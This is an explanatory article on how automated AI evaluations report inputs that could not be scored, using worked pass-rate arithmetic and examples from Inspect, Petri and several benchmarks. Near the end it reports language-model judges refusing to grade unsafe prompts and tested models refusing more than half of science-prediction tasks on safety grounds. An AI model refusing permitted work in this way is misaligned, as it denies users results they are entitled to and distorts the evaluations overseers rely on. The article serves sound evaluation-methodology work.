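# Reporting the inputs an automated audit could not score alongside its pass rate

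## What does a pass rate leave out when some inputs cannot be scored?

In an automated audit of an AI system, software, often a language model, decides whether each result passes. The auditor runs the system on every input in a set, such as questions to a medical chatbot, and sends the replies to a scorer, the software that gives each reply a verdict. The main result is usually a pass rate, the share of inputs on which the system did what the test required. Auditors use software because it can score thousands of replies and applies the same test to each. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual test items without a person directly judging whether each is correct.

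The simplest scorers compare a reply with an answer key. Many questions have no single right answer, so the auditor gives the reply and written criteria to a second language model to grade. Petri, a toolbox that Anthropic released in October 2025, also uses a model to create the test situations. An "auditor" model simulates scenarios for the system under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes such runs as automated alignment audits.

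An unscored input is one that belonged to the audit but received neither a pass nor a fail. This can happen when a grader produces text from which the software cannot extract a verdict, or when the scoring program crashes. *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives an example with four test items: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one grade that the software could not parse. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it divides the one correct answer by the two scored items. The accuracy leaves out the other two items, so it is the same as if the run had contained only two.

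### One run, two pass rates

Take an audit of 1,000 inputs, all of which the test criterion applies to.

| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Pass | 855 |
| Fail | 45 |
| Unscored | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The observed pass rate is the share of passes among the inputs the scorer managed to judge, which here is 855/900, or 95.0%. It is also correct to divide the same 855 passes by all 1,000 inputs the auditor ran, which gives 85.5%, the share of all inputs with a confirmed pass.

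A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell that 100 inputs went unscored. A pass rate of 95.0% could also come from a run of 900 inputs that were all scored. A pass rate of 85.5% could come from a run of 1,000 with 145 real failures, and a reader who takes it that way will think the system fails about one time in seven. The auditor observed only 45 failures and doesn't know how the other 100 inputs would have come out. The pass rate for the full 1,000 could be anything from 85.5%, if all 100 would have failed, to 95.5%, if all 100 would have passed.

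The same choice arises in published results. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and who qualifies for a funded vaccine. Its scorer required an exact match to a key. One model, Claude Fable 5, got 111 of 135 scored questions right, or 82.2%. Two more of its replies could not be parsed, and counting them as wrong lowers the score to 111 of 137, or 81.0%. The gap is small because only two replies are involved, and Epstein reports both figures. Another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, returned 67 empty replies out of 284. Epstein left it out of the results, reasoning that any score would rest on a biased subset of the questions.

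### Three meanings of "coverage"

Scoring coverage is the share of applicable inputs that received a verdict. In the example, it is 900/1,000, or 90%. Multiplying it by the pass rate among scored inputs (95.0%) gives the share of all applicable inputs that passed (85.5%), so a reader who has any two of these three numbers can work out the third.

Scoring coverage depends on whether a report counts responses or individual scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested several language models as graders of an AI dental hygiene coach and asked each to score 1,200 responses on seven metrics, for 8,400 scores per grader. One of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, left 137 scores missing. That is 1.6% of its scores, but they were spread across 125 responses, or 10.4% of the total. If a response needs all seven scores before it can pass, coverage is 89.6%, whereas a report that counted individual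 scores would put it at 98.4%.

"Coverage" can also mean how much of the relevant domain a test set represents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses this sense when it asks evaluators choosing a benchmark to consider "coverage across the space of relevant tasks". A set of a thousand questions about adult vaccination has 100% scoring coverage if every question receives a verdict, but it contains no evidence about children.

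Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) define coverage in a way that is easier to confuse with scoring coverage. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, they break a system's expected behaviour down into acceptance criteria, each a statement that someone can check against a single response. Coverage is the weighted share of applicable criteria with a recorded judgement, and "cannot be determined" counts as a recorded judgement. If each input in the running example tested one criterion of equal weight, and the auditor recorded all 100 unscored inputs as "cannot be determined", coverage in their sense would be 100%, while scoring coverage would be 90%. They report the "cannot be determined" rate separately, so the gap is visible, but someone who copied only the coverage figure into another report would leave it out.

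"Coverage" also has a statistical meaning, which concerns confidence intervals. A pass rate comes from a sample of inputs, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. A confidence interval is a range around the observed rate that reflects this variation. If an auditor drew many fresh samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. Statisticians call the proportion that actually do "coverage". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals from the standard textbook formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This figure does not measure the share of replies that got a verdict.

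For 855 passes out of 900, a 95% interval by Wilson's method (one of those that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples) runs from about 93.4% to 96.2%. The calculation uses only those two counts, so the interval would be the same whether the audit had lost no inputs, 100, or 5,000. If all 100 unscored inputs would have failed, the pass rate for the full set would be 85.5%, far below the interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn more generally that the 95% is a property of a long run of intervals from valid statistical models, and that a model is valid only if its assumptions about how the data came about are true. Using an interval from 900 verdicts to describe all 1,000 inputs assumes that the missing 100 would have resembled the rest.

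Domain coverage can affect the width of a confidence interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because it also allows for chance in which questions were included. The extra width does not account for questions that were included but never got a verdict.

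These meanings of coverage get mixed up in practice, sometimes inside one table. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, corrects its own results, in which one coverage column held two different measures. Three values were the rates at which outputs passed a verification step, and the fourth was the rate at which the scorer abstained. The correction splits the column in two and withdraws a test that compared the values. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (2026), a medical imaging study, recommends reporting coverage with its denominator, the rule for which cases were eligible and how missing cases were handled.

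### Unscored, not applicable and wrongly scored

An input is not applicable when, under a stated rule, the criterion has no bearing on it. Hollek and colleagues use the example of a public health chatbot during a measles outbreak, and one of their criteria is that replies about public transport must explain how measles spreads. That criterion does not apply to a reply about booking a vaccination, and they leave "not applicable" results out of their calculations. If the grader could not make sense of a reply about buses, that input is unscored. It stays in the count of applicable inputs because the criterion applies and there is a right verdict, even though the audit failed to find it.

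The 1,000 inputs in the running example are those left after the auditor removed every input that was not applicable. If the auditor had started with 1,050 and set 50 aside under the rule, scoring coverage would still be 900/1,000. The auditor has to set the rule before there are any results. Otherwise, the auditor could relabel the 100 unscored inputs as not applicable, which would raise scoring coverage to 100%, leave the pass rate at 95.0%, and remove any sign of the gap from the report.

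Excluding a question and failing to score a reply can produce the same denominator. Epstein set aside five of the 142 questions by rule, because the guideline gives no directive on them, and scored those separately. That leaves 137 for the main result, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each have a denominator of 136. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one more question was left out because it still carried a tag that excluded it from the main score, which Epstein later changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one reply that could not be parsed. The results table doesn't show this difference, so readers know about it only because Epstein accounts for every missing answer in the text.

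Scoring coverage does not reveal wrongly scored inputs, because they still have a verdict. One of Epstein's questions asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after an episode of acute rheumatic fever, and the answer key came from a 2017 review that a newer guideline had superseded. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old answer and were marked correct. No verdict was missing, and when Epstein corrected the key, every model's score moved by 0.7 points but no denominator changed. Finding such errors requires comparing the scorer with an independent judgement, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human ones on a representative sample.

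Wrongly scored results can become unscored ones. Epstein also ran every question a second time with the text of the governing rule in the prompt. For the rheumatic fever question, that text was outdated, so even a new answer key could not make the replies scorable, and 28 results went from wrongly scored to unscored.

### Who acts on a pass rate

Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a model and to decide whether to release one. A change in the unscored share between two versions can look like a change in the model. If the next version in the running example also passed 855 inputs and failed 45 but left 50 of 950 unscored, its observed pass rate would still be 95.0%, but its passes as a share of all inputs would rise from 85.5% to 90.0%.

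Buyers read the results second-hand. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. These readers are deciding whether to buy a system and how to use it. If a hospital buys a chatbot, the chatbot will get the kinds of questions the scorer could not judge as well as the kinds it could.

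Regulators need to know whether a developer's evidence meets a legal or quasi-legal standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that explains how its safety practices align with that code and with California's law on frontier AI. Epstein proposes a more direct rule for medicine, under which a clinical product may use any model that meets a set standard on local rules. In his own test, a model passes if its whole confidence interval lies above 95% and fails if the whole interval lies below, and the result is undecided if the interval crosses 95%.

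Under that rule, the verdict in the running example depends on how the 100 unscored inputs are treated. If they are left out, the pass rate is 855/900, and the verdict is "undecided" because the interval crosses 95%. Counting them as failures gives 855/1,000, with an interval from about 83.2% to 87.5%, and the system fails. Epstein's software avoids this choice by giving no verdict while any result is missing, and it withheld one when 38 of 7,952 results were missing. He then applied the rule by hand to the leading model, whose interval also crossed the threshold.

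Pass rates also serve as evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The reader, who may be a regulator or a company's own board, has to decide whether each claim follows from its evidence. If 855 of 1,000 inputs passed, the claim "The system passed 95% of the inputs we tested" does not follow.

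## Why do inputs go unscored, and what do evaluation tools do with them?

To score an input, an automated audit needs the system under test to reply, the scorer or grader to judge the reply, the software to keep running, and the test to contain a usable standard. When one of these fails, the input may be left without a verdict, counted as a fail, or dropped from the records, because each tool has its own rules. The unscored count in a report therefore depends on the tool as well as on what went wrong.

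### The system under test

A system can return nothing, refuse to answer, or answer in a form the scorer can't read, such as a paragraph where the prompt asked for one letter. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, normally treats all of these as wrong answers. It provides one label for wrong or unusable replies and another for empty replies and refusals that the scorer detects, but both are worth zero and stay in the denominator. Under that policy, the model that Epstein left out of his results would have received a zero for each of its empty replies.

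Inspect used to raise an error when a reply to a multiple-choice question had no readable answer, but now counts the reply as incorrect, according to its older release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces. Llama 3 and 3.1 models failed to give an answer especially often, according to the same notes. Inspect's current policy removes errored items from the denominator but keeps incorrect ones, so a change like this can lower a model's accuracy even if its replies stay the same. Anyone comparing an old result with a new one needs to know which version of Inspect produced each.

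### The grader

A grader fails when its output contains no verdict the software can extract. It might describe the reply without grading it, decline to judge, or reach its length limit before giving a grade.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked seven language models to score answers from 1 to 10 and output only one integer, and they cut off each output at 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Software then searched each output for a valid score. The share of outputs without one ran from 0.9% to 2.6%. The last four columns of the table divide each model's failures by cause.

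| Grader | Outputs with no valid score | Grade in words | Number out of range | Range, such as "7–8" | Cut off before the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 42% | 26% | 21% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 35% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.4% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 30% | 22% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8% | 22% | 19% | 12% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1% | 28% | 21% | 11% | 40% |
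| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |

At these rates, an audit of 1,000 inputs would leave between 9 and 26 without a verdict. The seven graders are older models, and newer ones may do better. But the seven only had to write a single integer, which is about the easiest format for a grader. A grader that has to return several scores for each reply, as in the test of the dental hygiene coach, has more chances to miss one.

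Some of these failures contain a usable judgement. If a grader writes "7–8" in an audit with a pass mark of 6, both ends of the range would pass, and the verdict is missing only because the software accepts a single integer. "Well done" is harder to convert to a score, and an output that stops before the score can't be converted at all. An auditor who saves the grader's text can tell these cases apart and may be able to recover some of them.

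The breakdown by cause is less reliable than the overall rates because the figures for cut-off outputs are inconsistent. For Qwen3-14B, 1.8% of outputs failed, and 47% of those stopped before the score. That is about 0.85% of all outputs, yet Xu and colleagues report that only 0.4% reached the length limit. The figures for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues logged the failures, excluded them from their analysis and checked whether the exclusion could have skewed the results. They were studying how graders respond to irrelevant cues, such as a note claiming that most reviewers disliked an answer, so they compared failures on the original answers with failures on the versions that carried cues. The share for each cause of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between the two. They also calculated that treating every cut-off output as a maximally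 biased score would move their main results by less than 0.02 points.

A similar mix of causes in both groups doesn't show that the unscored answers resembled the scored ones. The grader might have failed more often on poor answers in both groups. The 0.02-point calculation covers only outputs that reached the length limit (at most 0.8% for any grader), not grades in words or numbers out of range. These gaps probably matter little for this study, since the failure rates are low and the main effects are much larger than 0.02 points. The same argument would be weaker for an audit with 10% of its verdicts missing.

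### The machinery

Software failures include network interruptions, errors from the service that hosts a model, bugs in the scoring code, and cases where a container (the isolated environment in which an agent works) stops unexpectedly. UK AISI distinguishes transient failures, which a retry may resolve, from defects, which will recur until someone changes the code, the inputs or the environment.

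Timeouts are harder to attribute, because the fault may lie with the program or with the machine running it. Dong (2026) counted seven programs that never finished as defective and kept them in the results of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a study of how well language models find faults in code and scientific work.

A fault in the test software can also look like a failure of the tested system. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a version of Inspect released on 31 October 2026 fixed a fault that cut off long replies from Google's Gemini models at a per-request output limit. If a reply was cut off before its final answer, a scorer looking for that answer would mark the reply as incorrect, and the unscored count would stay the same.

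### The test itself

Sometimes the test provides no standard to judge by, even though nothing is wrong with the reply or the grader. In Inspect, the multiple-choice scorer raises an error if a question has no options, and the mathematics scorer raises one if it can't read any of the reference answers. Dong removed two programming problems before the study began because their own reference solutions failed the tests.

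*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard. The benchmark tests customer-service agents in regulated areas such as banking and insurance, and each task lists the rules an agent must follow. If a task refers to a rule the grader has no code for, the grader raises an error. Without that check, an agent could fail a task because of a rule nobody had programmed.

A reply can even pass when there is nothing to compare it with. Two of Inspect's text-matching scorers simplify the reference answer before comparing it with the reply. Until a release on 6 October 2026, they gave a perfect score if the simplified reference was empty, according to UK AISI.

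Vague specifications are harder to detect because the scorer usually still returns a verdict. Suppose a programming problem asks for the largest number in a list but doesn't specify the result for an empty list. A hidden test might require zero. A program that returns an error would fail that test, even though the problem did not rule out an error.

Dong found many possible cases of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to 540 problems twice, with some of the tests visible to it. In 110 cases the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Other language models then audited the code without seeing the hidden tests, and the first three families of auditor failed to flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any reading. Two models later reviewed those 57 and agreed that in 44 of them (77%) the problem statement did not determine the value the hidden test expected.

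All 44 programs received a "fail" verdict. An auditor who decided that these problems had no right answer would have to move them from the failures to the unscored inputs. The two reviewers put 68 of the full 110 in the same category, so this decision could change what the benchmark appears to measure.

The evidence for these labels is fairly weak. The reviewers assigned them after the results were known, reversing an earlier classification of the same cases. One reviewer was the AI agent that had run the study, and no person rated anything. The labels do have some outside support from another research team, which had described twelve problems from one of the same benchmarks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of them appear among Dong's faulty programs, and the reviewers had labelled nine of those eleven as undetermined.

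### How Inspect records each failure

How Inspect treats an input depends on what the scorer does. The table summarises UK AISI's rules for a scorer that judges each input once.

| What happened | What Inspect records | In the denominator? | In the unscored count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested system gave a wrong, malformed or empty reply | A score of zero | Yes | No |
| The grader's verdict was unreadable | An unscored result, with the reason | No | Yes |
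| The scoring code crashed, or the reference was unusable | An error on that input | No | No |
| The scorer returned the value `None` | No score entry | No | No |

In UK AISI's four-item example, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, two scored items, and one unscored item, whose grade was unreadable. The item that hit a scoring error is in neither count, so a reader has to look for it in the records of individual items. Someone who added the two counts would think the run had three items and calculate scoring coverage as 2/3 instead of 2/4.

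The same thing can happen in a larger audit. Suppose 60 of the 100 unscored inputs in the running example had unreadable grades and the other 40 crashed during scoring. Inspect would report 900 scored inputs and 60 unscored ones. Coverage calculated from those figures would be 900/960, or 93.8%, instead of 90%.

An accuracy of 0.5 also assumes that the run continued after the error. Inspect stops at the first error by default, so the auditor must have set it to continue or to tolerate some number of errors. Another setting makes Inspect score whatever work the tested system had finished when an error interrupted it. With that setting on, if the error had interrupted the tested system and Inspect had marked the partial work as incorrect, the accuracy would have been 1/3. An audit with one error and one unreadable grade can therefore report 50%, report 33%, or stop without a final result, depending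 on the settings and when the error occurs.

### Why a malformed answer counts and a malformed grade does not

Inspect treats unreadable output differently depending on whether it came from the system being tested or from the grader. When the prompt includes an instruction to finish with a single letter, following it is part of the task, so a system that doesn't has done worse than one that does. An unreadable grade gives no information about the reply, because the grader is part of the measuring equipment.

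UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, a guide for people who write their own scoring code, contains a simplified version of a built-in grader. The code puts the question, the tested system's reply, the criterion and the grading instructions into one prompt and sends it to the grading model. It then searches the model's output for a grade in the expected format and returns that grade. If it finds none, it returns an unscored result and keeps the model's full output as the explanation. The guide also includes a scorer for arithmetic questions, which marks a reply as incorrect if it finds no number in it.

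With Inspect's default instructions, a grader can choose C for correct or I for incorrect, and the test's author can add P for partial credit. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the technical reference, explains that a final verdict outside the permitted set leaves the item unscored. If a grader writes P when partial credit is off, Inspect doesn't convert it to C or I, or fall back on a grade from earlier in the grader's reasoning. This loses some verdicts but avoids guessing at them.

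Epstein's two scores for Claude Fable 5 show the difference this makes. Inspect's rule for malformed answers would give the lower score, 81.0%, because it counts the two unreadable replies as wrong. If a grader had judged those two replies and its verdicts had been unreadable, Inspect would have given the higher score, 82.2%.

The rule works only if the software accepts the format that the prompt requested. If the prompt asks for a letter and the software accepts only "Answer: B", a system that replies "B" gets a zero for a correct answer. UK AISI tells test authors to make the two formats match. The cause of a failure can also be less clear than the rule implies. A very long reply might leave the grader no room for a verdict, and Inspect would still record this as the grader's failure. There is also disagreement about whether to exclude unreadable grades from the denominator at all.

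### How unscored inputs disappear from the count

Inspect's unscored count can be zero even when verdicts are missing. One reason is that a scorer can return `None`, which UK AISI intends for inputs outside the scorer's scope. If a test mixes programming questions with essays, the scorer for code can return `None` for each essay. Inspect then creates no score and adds nothing to the unscored count, which is reasonable because the criterion doesn't apply to essays. But a scorer's author can also return `None` when a judgement fails. Those inputs would also be left out of the denominator, and the summary wouldn't distinguish them from inputs that were out of scope.

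Averaging can hide missing verdicts too. Auditors often run each input several times because a language model may answer differently each time. Inspect averages the results for each input before it calculates accuracy. If an input is run twice, and one attempt is correct and the other is unscored, the default average is 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored input and no unscored ones. If the unscored attempt had been marked incorrect, the average would have been 0.5.

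If an auditor ran each of 1,000 inputs twice and got a verdict on only one of the two attempts, Inspect would report 1,000 scored inputs and none unscored, although half of the 2,000 attempts had no verdict. The auditor can recover the true count from the records of individual attempts, which still contain the unscored results. Averaging turns the "no answer" label into a plain zero, and it can discard the recorded reasons when they differ between attempts.

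Tests with more than one scorer need a separate count for each scorer. If the first scorer finishes before the second one crashes, Inspect still includes the first score in that scorer's results, so the input is in the first scorer's denominator but not the second's.

Software faults can also remove results. UK AISI lists two that it fixed in October 2026. Interrupting a run could lose an input that Inspect had already scored, and an incomplete log file could look like an empty one. Inspect now raises an error in the second case. The tidyverse project fixed a fault in vitals, its evaluation package for the R programming language, that deleted scores from the logs of some model-graded tests. The summary doesn't show that such results are missing, but an auditor can detect the loss by comparing the number of inputs in the final report with the number at the start.

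### Other tools and other rules

Inspect treats malformed answers and malformed grades differently, which is one of several policies. Xu and colleagues excluded every grader output without a valid score, as Inspect would. Epstein's software reports no verdict on a model until it has every result.

Yu and colleagues count more outcomes as failures. If an agent in CXBench runs out of conversation turns or tool calls before it completes a task, they keep the run in the denominator and don't repeat it. Their grading model is supposed to give both an overall verdict and a list of findings, but if the list is empty, the grader accepts the incomplete judgement and uses the verdict alone.

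Dong kept unresolved cases in the denominator of one calculation. Auditors had flagged 20 programs that passed all their tests. To find out how many of the complaints were justified, Dong checked whether each program disagreed with the reference solution on inputs taken from the auditors' findings. Two programs disagreed with it, and nine agreed on every input. The findings for the other nine yielded no valid input, so the check could neither confirm nor refute those complaints. Dong reports two out of 20, or 10%. Excluding the unresolved cases would give two out of 11, or 18%.

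How a tool handles special values can also affect what it reports. Many programs represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and Inspect uses it for unscored results. In vitals, accuracy used to be NaN when every answer scored zero, so a complete failure could look like a missing result. The tidyverse developers have since changed that value to 0. In Inspect, if a scorer returns the word "pass", the default settings convert it to zero because Inspect uses a different code for a correct answer. Every pass is then counted as a fail, and the report still shows full scoring coverage.

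For these reasons, readers need to know which tool and version the auditor used and which outcomes the tool left out. They cannot work out what happened to the unscored inputs from "we used the default settings" alone.

### Retries

An auditor can also rerun an input after a failed attempt. If the second attempt works, the input gets a verdict and coverage goes up, but the results may no longer show that the first attempt failed.

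In CXBench, for example, Yu and colleagues tested seven models on 120 tasks and report 840 runs, one for each combination of model and task. Agents achieved the requested outcome in 69.3% of runs, but also followed all the required steps in only 13.8%. Coverage appears complete, with no run missing from either figure, because the researchers repeated runs that network failures had interrupted and kept one for each combination. They say that the 840 records don't include every attempt, and that the results therefore don't measure how reliably an agent works the first time, but they don't say how many attempts they replaced.

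Only a network failure could trigger a retry, so no run was repeated because an agent had done badly. That rules out the worst abuse, rerunning failures until they pass. Some risk remains, because long conversations make more network requests and so have more chances to be interrupted. If agents also make more mistakes in long conversations, the interrupted attempts would have included more than their share of failures. A count of retries for each model and task would help readers judge whether this matters.

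When Inspect retries an item after an error, it can rerun the tested system as well as the scorer. The new reply may differ from the old one, so a crash in the scoring code can give the system a second chance at the question. An unreadable grade doesn't trigger a retry, because Inspect treats the scoring as complete, and its built-in graders don't request a second verdict. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that scores saved replies without generating new ones, so an auditor can get a new grade for the original reply.

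Suppose all 100 unscored inputs in the running example had crashed, and the auditor reran each one once, successfully. The report would show 1,000 inputs, 1,000 verdicts and 100% scoring coverage, even though 100 of the audit's 1,100 attempts (9.1%) had ended without a verdict. A buyer could reasonably ignore crashes caused by an unreliable network. But if the system itself caused them, for example by using up all the memory in its container, they could recur after the buyer starts using it.

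## When does leaving out unscored inputs change the result?

Leaving unscored inputs out of the denominator distorts a pass rate when those inputs would have passed at a different rate from the scored ones. The size of the distortion depends on how far apart the two rates are and on how many inputs went unscored.

### The size of the error

The true pass rate is the share of all applicable inputs that would have passed if the scorer had judged every one. It is a weighted average of two rates. Let *u* be the unscored share, *s* the pass rate among scored inputs, and *m* the rate at which the unscored inputs would have passed. Then:

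true pass rate = (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *m*

The observed pass rate is simply *s*, so the error is:

observed − true = *s* − (1 − *u*) × *s* − *u* × *m* = *u* × (*s* − *m*)

In the running example, *u* is 10% and *s* is 95%. If half of the unscored inputs would pass, *m* is 50%, and the error is 10% of 45 points, or 4.5 points. The counts agree. Adding those 50 passes to the 855 already scored gives 905 out of 1,000, so the true rate is 90.5% and the reported 95% is 4.5 points too high.

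| Unscored inputs that would pass | True pass rate | Error in the observed 95.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 95.5% | 0.5 points too low |
| 95 of 100 | 95.0% | None |
| 80 of 100 | 93.5% | 1.5 points too high |
| 50 of 100 | 90.5% | 4.5 points too high |
| 20 of 100 | 87.5% | 7.5 points too high |
| 0 of 100 | 85.5% | 9.5 points too high |

Leaving out the unscored inputs can overstate the pass rate much more than it can understate it. The observed rate is already close to 100%, so the unscored inputs could have a much lower pass rate than the scored ones but not a much higher one.

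Auditing more inputs narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the error. With 10,000 inputs and the same three rates, the error would still be 4.5 points. The formula also works for average scores, so it applies to tests that grade on a scale.

### Two conditions under which exclusion is harmless

The error is *u* multiplied by (*s* − *m*), so it is negligible if almost every input got a verdict (*u* is close to zero) or if the unscored inputs would have passed at about the same rate as the rest (*s* − *m* is close to zero). With 1% unscored, for example, the error cannot exceed one percentage point. Similar pass rates are plausible when the reason inputs went unscored has nothing to do with the quality of the reply, such as a random network fault.

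Sometimes an auditor can show that exclusion makes little difference. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgements from seven language models, and 94.2% of them contained a readable verdict. The study calculated each model's error rate with the unreadable judgements counted as positive, counted as negative, and dropped. For five of the seven models, the choice of method changed the rate by less than 0.02, and the largest change was 0.061. But the smallest model gave no readable verdict in 23% of its judgements, so the overall figure of 94.2% is a poor guide to that model.

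An auditor can check the first condition by counting, but the second depends on *m*, which is unknown because the unscored inputs have no verdicts. The best available evidence of *m* is usually the kind of input that went unscored.

### Which replies are hard to grade

Graders often fail on long, difficult or harmful material, and a tested system may also do worse on it. In the test of the AI dental hygiene coach, the missing scores clustered in particular graders and metrics and, for Gemma-4-31B-it, in longer prompts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also reports that retrying the missing items on the locally run graders produced the same gaps, because those graders used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. These graders therefore failed consistently on particular replies.

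Difficulty can have the same effect. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested small language models as reward models, which score replies so that other software can choose between them or train on them. Many of the unreadable outputs came from models that could not reach a clear judgement and instead declared a tie, hedged, or wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge. On one test of instruction-following, models that ranked several replies together gave a valid verdict 66.8% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the study's own method. According to the study, accuracy on valid verdicts alone describes a smaller and probably easier set of cases.

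Missing verdicts can also remove whole questions from the result. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader accepted or rejected 210 responses, with a pass mark of five checklist elements. Thirty of its outputs were unreadable, including those for every response to two of the questions. On the 180 responses it scored, the grader was right 92.8% of the time. Counting the 30 unreadable outputs as errors lowers that to 79.5%. Counting them as rejections gives 85.2%, which implies that 12 of the 30 responses deserved rejection. These figures measure the accuracy of the grader, not of a tested system, but the arithmetic is the same. Leaving out one verdict in seven raised the result by 7.6 or 13.3 points, depending on how the unreadable outputs are counted.

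The clearest measurements concern harmful content. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages and English, and wanted a language model to judge other models' replies. One unsafe prompt asks for a fiery speech accusing the United States of plotting a coup in Togo. The team tried three models as judges, retried each blocked judgement up to three times, and counted those that still failed.

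| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable 5's rates are based on fewer prompts than the others because the researchers stopped its trial early to save money. But the gap between safe and unsafe prompts is far too large to be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the gap depends on the grader.

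When unsafe prompts go unscored more often than safe ones, the pass rate describes a different mix of prompts. Of the 883 English prompts in Claude Fable 5's trial, 533 (60%) were unsafe. Of the 536 that received a judgement, 198 (37%) were unsafe. Suppose a tested system responded well to 95% of the safe prompts and 75% of the unsafe ones. Its true pass rate over all 883 would be 82.9%, but the observed rate would be about 87.6%. This calculation assumes that the unsafe prompts without a judgement were no harder than those with one, so the error comes entirely from the change in mix. Reporting separate pass rates for safe and unsafe prompts would remove that error, but if the judge refused the worst of the unsafe prompts, the unsafe pass rate would still be somewhat wrong.

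Losing even a few inputs can matter. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a test with six safety questions in which the judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of them for every model tested, whatever the reply. The safety average was therefore based on four questions, which the original results did not mention. The models were still compared on the same questions, but the average no longer described the six-question test, and a judge that refuses on safety grounds is unlikely to have refused the two mildest questions.

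When the software finds no verdict, a refusal looks the same as a garbled grade. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore record refusals flagged by the model's provider separately from unreadable output in *JudgeSense*. An auditor who separates the two can see whether the missing verdicts are related to harmful content.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a second system takes the same 1,000-input audit, passes 930 and fails 70, with none unscored. Its pass rate is 93.0%, so it ranks below the first system's observed 95.0%. The first system has 855 confirmed passes and needs 75 more to match the second. If fewer than 75 of its 100 unscored inputs would pass, the second system is better and the ranking is wrong.

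A pass rate of 75% on the unscored inputs would be well below the 95% on the scored ones, so the reversal requires the unscored inputs to be noticeably harder. That is quite plausible if the grader refused to judge replies about weapons, but very unlikely if a network fault left inputs unscored at random.

Leaving out invalid answers has changed a published ranking. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests language models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling based on the time of birth. When invalid answers count as wrong, the top three models are Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. When they are left out, Qwen3.8-Max moves from third to first. The paper uses the ranking that counts invalid answers as its main result, because the other depends on which requests got through the gateway that connected the test to the models.

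Refusals by the tested system can have a larger effect. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. They tested thirteen configurations (combinations of a model, its settings and the software around it) on 100 public tasks each, and 1,155 of the 1,300 runs produced a score. Two of the models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, refused more than half of their tasks on safety grounds, most often in chemistry, biology and medicine. On the tasks they completed, both are in the top group of six, whose average scores range from 0.393 to 0.478.

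Those averages measure how well the models predict when they answer, not what a chemist would get from using them. If each refusal scored 0, the same as guessing, the average of a model that refused more than half its tasks would fall by more than half. Even the highest average, 0.478, would drop below 0.24, close to the lowest of the thirteen (0.227).

Tu and colleagues also compare all the configurations on the 28 tasks that every one completed. The two models that refused most often largely determined which tasks those were. The other eleven configurations have 94 completed tasks in common.

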